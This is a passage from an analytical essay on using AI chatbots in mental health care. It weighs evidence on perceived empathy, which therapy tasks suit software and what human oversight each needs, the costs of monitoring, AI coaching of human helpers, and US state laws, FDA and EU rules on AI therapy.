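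None of these experiments followed anyone through a course of treatment, so they don't show that the drop in perceived empathy makes therapy work less well. Perry lists this as a question for future research. We can estimate what to expect. Clients' ratings of empathy had a correlation of .32 with outcome in the 2011 review by Elliott and colleagues. If that link were entirely causal, a penalty of 0.27 would worsen outcomes by

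0.27 × .32 = 0.09 standard deviations.

A trial would need about 2,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that. The penalty might also fade as people get used to a chatbot, or grow as they tire of it.

The treatment trials provide better evidence than this estimate. People who used Therabot, Woebot or ChatGPT in those trials knew they were typing to a program, so the results already include any reduction in benefit from knowing this. Some of them still became less depressed than people without a chatbot. Felt empathy therefore doesn't seem necessary to help with depression, at least in the short term.

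### Skills, grief and trust in people

The answer may be different for other goals. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that the abilities an empathic system needs depend on its use, and counts therapy among the uses where patients may need to feel truly cared for. Perry distinguishes two things clients want from therapy, practical tools and human connection, and expects AI to do better with the first. But clients can want both, change what they want over time, or be wrong about which they need. A client who asks for techniques may mostly be lonely, or may learn them best from someone they are fond of.

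If Mark wants to learn to use thought records, it matters little whether anyone cares how he gets on, except that he may give up if nobody does. This fits a study Perry cites of a therapist-supported internet treatment. Clients' relationship with the program predicted how much their symptoms improved, while their relationship with the therapist predicted whether they kept going with the treatment.

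Suppose Mark's father dies before they have talked. A chatbot could help Mark find words for what he had wanted to say, and might do it well at three in the morning. But he may also want someone else to know what his father was like and to be sorry that he is dead. No choice of words can supply that, because it depends on what another person knows and feels. The chatbot trials mostly measured depression and anxiety, so they don't show whether his grief would ease more slowly without such a person. Perry notes that people who call crisis lines mainly want someone to talk to, and she doubts that a bot would be enough for those who call repeatedly.

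The case for a human therapist is strongest when the client has trouble relating to other people. Someone who expects everyone to leave, or Rebecca, who couldn't bear anyone to be separate from her, has to learn something about human beings. A chatbot might let such clients rehearse, and it might be the only place to begin for someone too frightened to see a therapist. But at some point the client has to try what they've rehearsed with a person. That person need not be a therapist, so this doesn't rule out using a chatbot to prepare.

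### Whether "I understand" has to be believed

When a chatbot tells Mark "I understand how much that hurt", the sentence could mean that the program has connected the two halves of what he wrote, which may be true. It could also mean that the program knows what such a moment feels like, or that it cares that he was hurt. If chatbots feel nothing, both of those claims are false.

Both sides of the dispute object to deceiving people. Inzlicht and colleagues call it "dishonest and manipulative" to use empathic AI without telling them what it is. Montemayor and colleagues say that people with dementia might be less lonely if they mistook a machine's care for real care, but still think the deception is serious enough that carers should look for another way, such as supervised visits with real pets.

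The two groups disagree about how much benefit is left once people know the empathy comes from an AI. Montemayor and colleagues would accept a system that works like a "smart journal", giving people feedback on their feelings, but they don't expect it to have the effects of real empathy and don't want anyone to call it empathy. Inzlicht and colleagues compare chatbots to characters on television, who can move us even though we know they don't exist.

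The evidence favours Inzlicht on whether any benefit survives disclosure, since the first version of Woebot eased users' depression even though it openly told them its limits. Mark doesn't have to believe that anyone is moved by his story to notice, from an accurate reply, that the contrast with his brother hurt him. Disclosure should reduce the benefit only a little when it comes from thinking something through or doing an exercise, and most when the comfort depends on the client's mistaken belief that someone cares.

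A single disclosure may not be enough to prevent the mistake. Inzlicht and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT implied shared feeling while stating that it could not share feelings as humans do, and they wondered how much such disclaimers matter. Yirmiya and Fonagy think a convincing conversation can affect vulnerable users despite them. *Does your therapy bot really care about you?* (Novakovic, 2025) quotes a user who said a chatbot "checks in on me more than my friends and family do". Regular prompts from an app may look like concern even to someone who knows they are automatic.

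A chatbot can often avoid the false part of the sentence. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (2026) notes that a system can acknowledge distress without claiming to be a clinician who feels. It could tell Mark, "He asked your brother about his job and asked you about money. Many people would find that hurtful. Did you?" This keeps the accurate part, claims no feelings and lets him disagree. The label experiments changed only the stated author, not the wording, so they don't show whether people would find such a reply colder or whether it would help them less.

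## Which therapeutic work to give to AI, and under what rules

A clinic that wanted to use a chatbot with people like Mark would have to decide separately whether it should ask them about suicide, explain what a panic attack is, go over their thought records or answer them at three in the morning. All of these jobs need doing, but they take different amounts of understanding, and the evidence for giving them to a program is much better for some than for others.

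### Seven tasks

| Task | Understanding it needs | Evidence so far | Who must be able to step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Enough to follow up an unclear answer | Recent models judge simulated risk well but are weaker at exploring it | A clinician, who makes any diagnosis and sees anyone at risk |
| Psychoeducation (explaining a problem and its treatment) | Very little, if someone has checked the facts | Common in programs that work, but little sign that it does much alone | An editor, in advance |
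| Practising exercises | Little for a worksheet, more when the client gets stuck | Good for insomnia and fair for depression, even without AI | A guide who checks in weekly, or a therapist for exposure |
| Support between sessions | Knowing what client and therapist agreed | Indirect: people finish more of a program when someone checks in | The client's own therapist |
| Whole treatment of mild depression | A moderate amount, with tentative guesses | A small average benefit, mostly in weak trials | A clinician who sees warnings within a day |
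| Trauma work | A lot, including when to slow down | Programs help with a guide, with no clear effect without one | A therapist who leads the work |
| Crisis response | Connecting hints and asking directly | Mostly tests on simulated users | A trained person, within minutes |

The last column depends on how quickly a mistake does harm as well as on how much empathy the task takes. Mark can read a better explanation next week if a chatbot explains panic badly, but he may die before then if it fails to notice that he is suicidal.

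Even within a single task, only some parts may suit a program. The PHQ-9, which clinics use to screen for depression, asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of nine problems. The last is thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Any program can add up the answers, but "several days" on the last question could mean a passing thought or a plan, and someone has to find out which. Given how models did in the simulations, it makes sense for software to collect the answers and for a person to follow up on the last one.

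The table limits whole treatment to mild depression because people with severe depression gain much more from having a guide. Depression can also get worse during treatment, so the clinic needs a rule for moving people to more intensive care. It might repeat the PHQ-9 every two weeks and call anyone whose score rises by five points, whose score reaches 15, or who reports any suicidal thoughts. In this approach, which clinicians call stepped care, people start with the least intensive treatment likely to help them and move up if it doesn't. The rule doesn't require empathy from the chatbot, but it works only if a therapist is available to take over.

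On present evidence, trauma therapy needs a person in charge because survivors may accept a chatbot's wrong guesses too readily. Software could still help with less delicate parts of the treatment, such as a sleep diary.

### Four ways to combine people and programs

When a chatbot works alone, only the user follows the conversation as it happens. This arrangement costs little to run, and some people will confide only if no one else is following along. It suits worksheets and explanations, where mistakes are usually easy to correct.

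With human monitoring, the user talks to the chatbot while staff look out for trouble. Therabot's researchers could read its conversations because the trial was small. A larger service has to let software pick out the conversations that a person will read, and false alarms then make up most of the cost. Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot in a week and 150 of them show signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. A detector that catches 90% of those people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will produce

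135 + 999 = 1,134 cases a week.

At ten minutes each, the cases take about 190 hours a week to read, or nearly five full-time jobs. The company could set the detector to flag fewer people. If that cut wrong flags to 0.1% and the share of at-risk people caught to 60%, one person could read every case, but the service would miss 60 at-risk people a week instead of 15. With 800 million weekly users, the original, more sensitive setting would require about 38,000 reviewers.

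Monitoring also usually comes too late to stop a bad reply, because Mark may read it an hour before the staff do. If staff approved every reply first, he would lose the instant answer at three in the morning, and the service would lose most of its savings.

A chatbot can also support a client between sessions with a therapist. Mark and his therapist might agree on Tuesday that he will fill in two thought records. On Friday the chatbot reminds him and helps him when he gets stuck. Before the next session it sends her the records and points out that his shame has barely fallen, and she works out why. The chatbot spends time with Mark between sessions, but his therapist still does most of the work of understanding him, so she has a chance to notice within a week if the chatbot has misread him.

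A chatbot's summary may miss what matters, so the therapist should get the records themselves too. Mark may also tell the chatbot things he hides from her, as Sophie Rottenberg did with ChatGPT, so he and the therapist would need to agree at the start on what it will pass on. Passing on everything may make him stop confiding in it, but she may not learn that he is in danger if it passes on nothing.

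The remaining arrangement keeps the AI away from the client altogether and uses it to train the human helper.

### An AI coach for human helpers

Kumar and colleagues asked people to support a chatbot playing someone in trouble. The participants often felt empathy without showing it, and most didn't realise this. While 87% of participants thought they had shown a good deal of understanding, a language model's scores matched that view in only 9% of cases.

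Each participant had three typed conversations, each lasting four minutes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get no training, two short videos by a human coach, written feedback from a language model after each of the first two conversations, or both the videos and the feedback. The model's feedback was mostly to acknowledge feelings, hold back advice and ask the other person to say more. Participants could also ask the model questions, such as how to validate an emotion.

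| Training | Gain in overall score (standard deviations) | Share who reliably improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.9% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| Both | 1.26 | 26.3% |

The last column shows how many people improved by more than measurement error could explain. The average gain from the AI coach is large for a few minutes of feedback, but only about a fifth of coached participants clearly improved. Coached participants did not start to sound like chatbots. They rarely copied the coach's suggested sentences, and they did not use the models' usual pattern of sympathy, paraphrase and advice more often.

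The scores may overstate how much the coach helped, because it taught much the same behaviours that the scoring model rewarded. As a check, Kumar's team had 150 other people compare pairs of conversations, and these people usually preferred the higher-scoring one. The team estimate that an observer would prefer a coached person's conversation about two-thirds of the time, but their own fitted curve gives a figure closer to 58% for the gain in score seen with coaching. Because a program played the person in trouble, the experiment can't show whether someone in real distress would have felt better.

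Even so, coaching avoids several of the objections to AI therapists. These participants already cared but lacked the right words, and language models have been best at wording. The client gets a person who can feel sympathy for him and has learned to show it. The helper also writes her own replies, so she doesn't need to label them as partly written by AI, a label that can make a message seem less empathic. Programs that rely on lay counsellors, such as the Friendship Bench in Zimbabwe, would be a good place to test whether coaching improves clients' health.

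### People who would otherwise get no help

Many people who might use a chatbot don't have the option of seeing a good therapist instead. Nearly 58 million American adults have a diagnosed mental illness, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use*. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes the popularity of chatbots partly to a shortage of providers, especially in rural areas, and to a health system that discourages providers from accepting insurance.

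For someone who would otherwise get no help, a waiting list is nearly the right comparison in a trial, because this person has no sympathetic company available. Judged against a waiting list, a chatbot probably helps a little with depression. But anyone with a phone can also use an unguided CBT program, which has better evidence. The access argument therefore supports several kinds of cheap help, and researchers still have to show that a chatbot improves on a worksheet, perhaps by getting people to finish it.

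The opposite worry is that cheap AI will replace better care. A simple calculation shows when the gain would outweigh the loss. Let *c* be the effect of a chatbot, *h* the effect of a human therapist, and *q* the share of the chatbot's users who would otherwise have seen one. Every user gains *c*, but that share also gives up *h*, so the average change is

*c* − *q* × *h*

which is positive if *q* is less than *c* / *h*. With 0.21 for chatbots and 0.43 for therapists, the figure after adjusting for unpublished trials, chatbots do good overall as long as fewer than 49% of their users would otherwise have had a therapist. If the true effect of chatbots is only 0.10, the limit falls to 23%.

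These numbers are rough because the two effects come from trials with different comparison groups. The calculation also treats all users alike, but people with severe depression would lose more by giving up a therapist. *q* can also change, because if an insurer pays for a chatbot and then cuts what it pays therapists, people lose care they didn't choose to give up. A health service could guard against this by offering the chatbot to people on its waiting list and letting them keep their place.

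Politicians and campaigners tend to mention only one side of this. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada's ban could deny residents "a new form of safe and effective treatment". Trials so far don't establish that chatbots in general are safe or effective. In a statement from the Colorado House Democrats, Senator Judy Amabile contrasts AI models that claim to offer "low-cost care" with the "quality, human care" that patients deserve. A law restricting AI doesn't provide that human care, though patients may well deserve it.

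### State laws that require a human

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Utah has a law on mental health chatbots but permits them. "Ban" is a loose term for some of the seven. Tennessee's law only stops people from advertising or presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026).

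| State | In force | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Companies may offer mental health chatbots if they disclose that these are AI and follow rules on data and advertising |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Companies may not offer AI built to do a therapist's work, and therapists may use AI only for administration |
| Illinois | August 2025 | A licensed professional must conduct all therapy, and may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients |
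| Vermont | June 2026 | A mental health professional must provide the service and approve what AI contributes, except in approved studies |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Nobody may present AI as a qualified mental health professional |
| Maine | July 2026 | Nobody may offer AI therapy without a licensed professional |
| Colorado | August 2026 | Therapists must take part in real time when AI communicates therapeutically with clients, and companies may not present AI as psychotherapy |
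| Rhode Island | June 2026 or January 2027 | A licensed professional must conduct therapy, but may let AI communicate with established patients |

The Rhode Island General Assembly's amended bill, the *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026), was to take effect on passage, but Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) gives the effective date as 1 January 2027.

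Illinois comes closest to writing a theory of empathy into law. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapeutic communication to include reflecting a client's thoughts and offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy". That covers passive reflection as well as deep understanding. If Mark's therapist gave him ELIZA to talk to between sessions, "Tell me more about your family" would probably count. A workbook would not count, because the Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. The therapist also may not let AI detect emotions, which could rule out a coach that reads Mark's messages and tells her he sounds ashamed. Fines go up to $10,000 per violation.

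But the Illinois definition applies only in a clinical or professional setting, so it probably doesn't cover Mark typing to ChatGPT at home. Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars AI systems that are "specifically programmed" to do what would be professional care if a person did it. That ban also seems not to cover a general-purpose chatbot, if its maker doesn't present it as a source of professional care. Both laws therefore mainly restrict products made for therapy. Someone who can't get a chatbot designed and monitored by clinicians can still confide in a general-purpose one. They may get nearly as much relief from depression, since ChatGPT did about as well as a therapy program in the trial by Kuta and colleagues, but no clinician will be monitoring the chatbot.

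Vermont's law is more flexible. According to VTDigger's *What's AI's place in mental health care* (2026), its main aim was "to prohibit independent AI therapy bots". The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lets professionals use AI if they review and approve the services, and allows research that an ethics board has approved. Illinois has no explicit exemption for research, which may make it harder to test whether chatbots work there. Vermont's definition of a professional also includes peer supporters and unlicensed psychotherapists on a state roster, so the law requires a human but no particular level of skill or understanding.

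The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* requires therapists to be present while a chatbot is treating a client. Reviewing the conversation afterwards isn't enough, so monitoring like Therabot's would not meet the requirement. However, the law comes closer than the other laws to sorting by task. It exempts tools for homework, journaling, psychoeducation and tracking progress, provided they don't diagnose or treat a disorder and they disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. It also exempts safety planning, in which a suicidal person writes down warning signs and whom to call. Grouping safety planning with breathing exercises is surprising, because a mistake in a safety plan could be fatal. A template for the plan is probably harmless, but someone should be available to go through it with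 the person.

### Rules that ask for evidence

Utah doesn't require a therapist to take part in the conversation. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) requires a mental health chatbot to tell users it is AI before they start, again if they return after more than a week, and whenever they ask. It also bars the chatbot's maker from selling users' messages or using them to choose advertisements.

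Another provision, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Mental health chatbots*, gives companies a defence against charges such as practising without a licence if they file a safety policy and follow it. Licensed therapists must help develop and review the chatbot. The company must put users' health before engagement and profit, and test that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist.

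That standard is demanding if taken literally, because only a large trial could show whether more people get worse. But the law doesn't require a trial. It requires regular reviews of whether the chatbot works but sets no minimum benefit, so a company could meet the standard with a chatbot that is safe but helps very little.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks at what a maker intends its product to do. Its *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines digital mental health devices as products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, among other purposes. The agency's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss devices of this kind that use generative AI. The chair said they would not focus on broadly available AI tools (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025). Venable's *The Mind, the Machine,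 and the Model Drift* (2025) reports that, as of December 2025, the FDA had not approved any generative AI tool for mental health. ICT Health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* reports that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for a mental health condition.

The effect of FDA clearance would vary by state. Rhode Island's bill exempts AI tools that the FDA has cleared, so a tool with enough evidence to win clearance could be used without a therapist. Vermont would still require a professional to prescribe or recommend the product. The laws in Illinois and Nevada make no exception for cleared tools, so as worded they would bar a chatbot from acting as a therapist even if it matched human therapists in a large trial.

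European and British rules also depend on the maker's intention. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or alleviate a disease. If it informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, an outside body generally has to check the evidence that it is safe and performs as intended before it goes on sale. The EU's AI Act adds a duty to tell people they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. Further duties, including human oversight, will apply to AI in devices that need an outside check, but not before August 2027. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency asks whether a mental health product has a medical purpose and whether its software does more than simple tasks such as displaying information. None of these rules requires the helper to be a person or to feel anything.

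A company can avoid most device rules by not claiming to treat anyone. Becker's Behavioral Health reports that the FDA doesn't regulate most AI mental health tools. Laws on "companion" chatbots cover some of what device rules miss. Moen, whose company makes an app, counts twelve such laws in eleven states. They require companies to tell users they are talking to AI and to have a procedure for referring people with suicidal thoughts to crisis services. In October 2026, New York enacted further restrictions to protect children, according to Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

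The American Psychological Association cannot ban anything, but its advice covers the general-purpose chatbots that device rules and therapy laws mostly miss. In November 2025 it warned people not to use generic chatbots as a substitute for a qualified professional, according to the University of Minnesota's *APA Health Advisory Warns Against Generative AI Chatbots for Mental Health Care*. That is sensible advice for anyone who can see a professional, but people on a waiting list also need to know which tasks they can safely try with a chatbot in the meantime, and when to stop and call someone.
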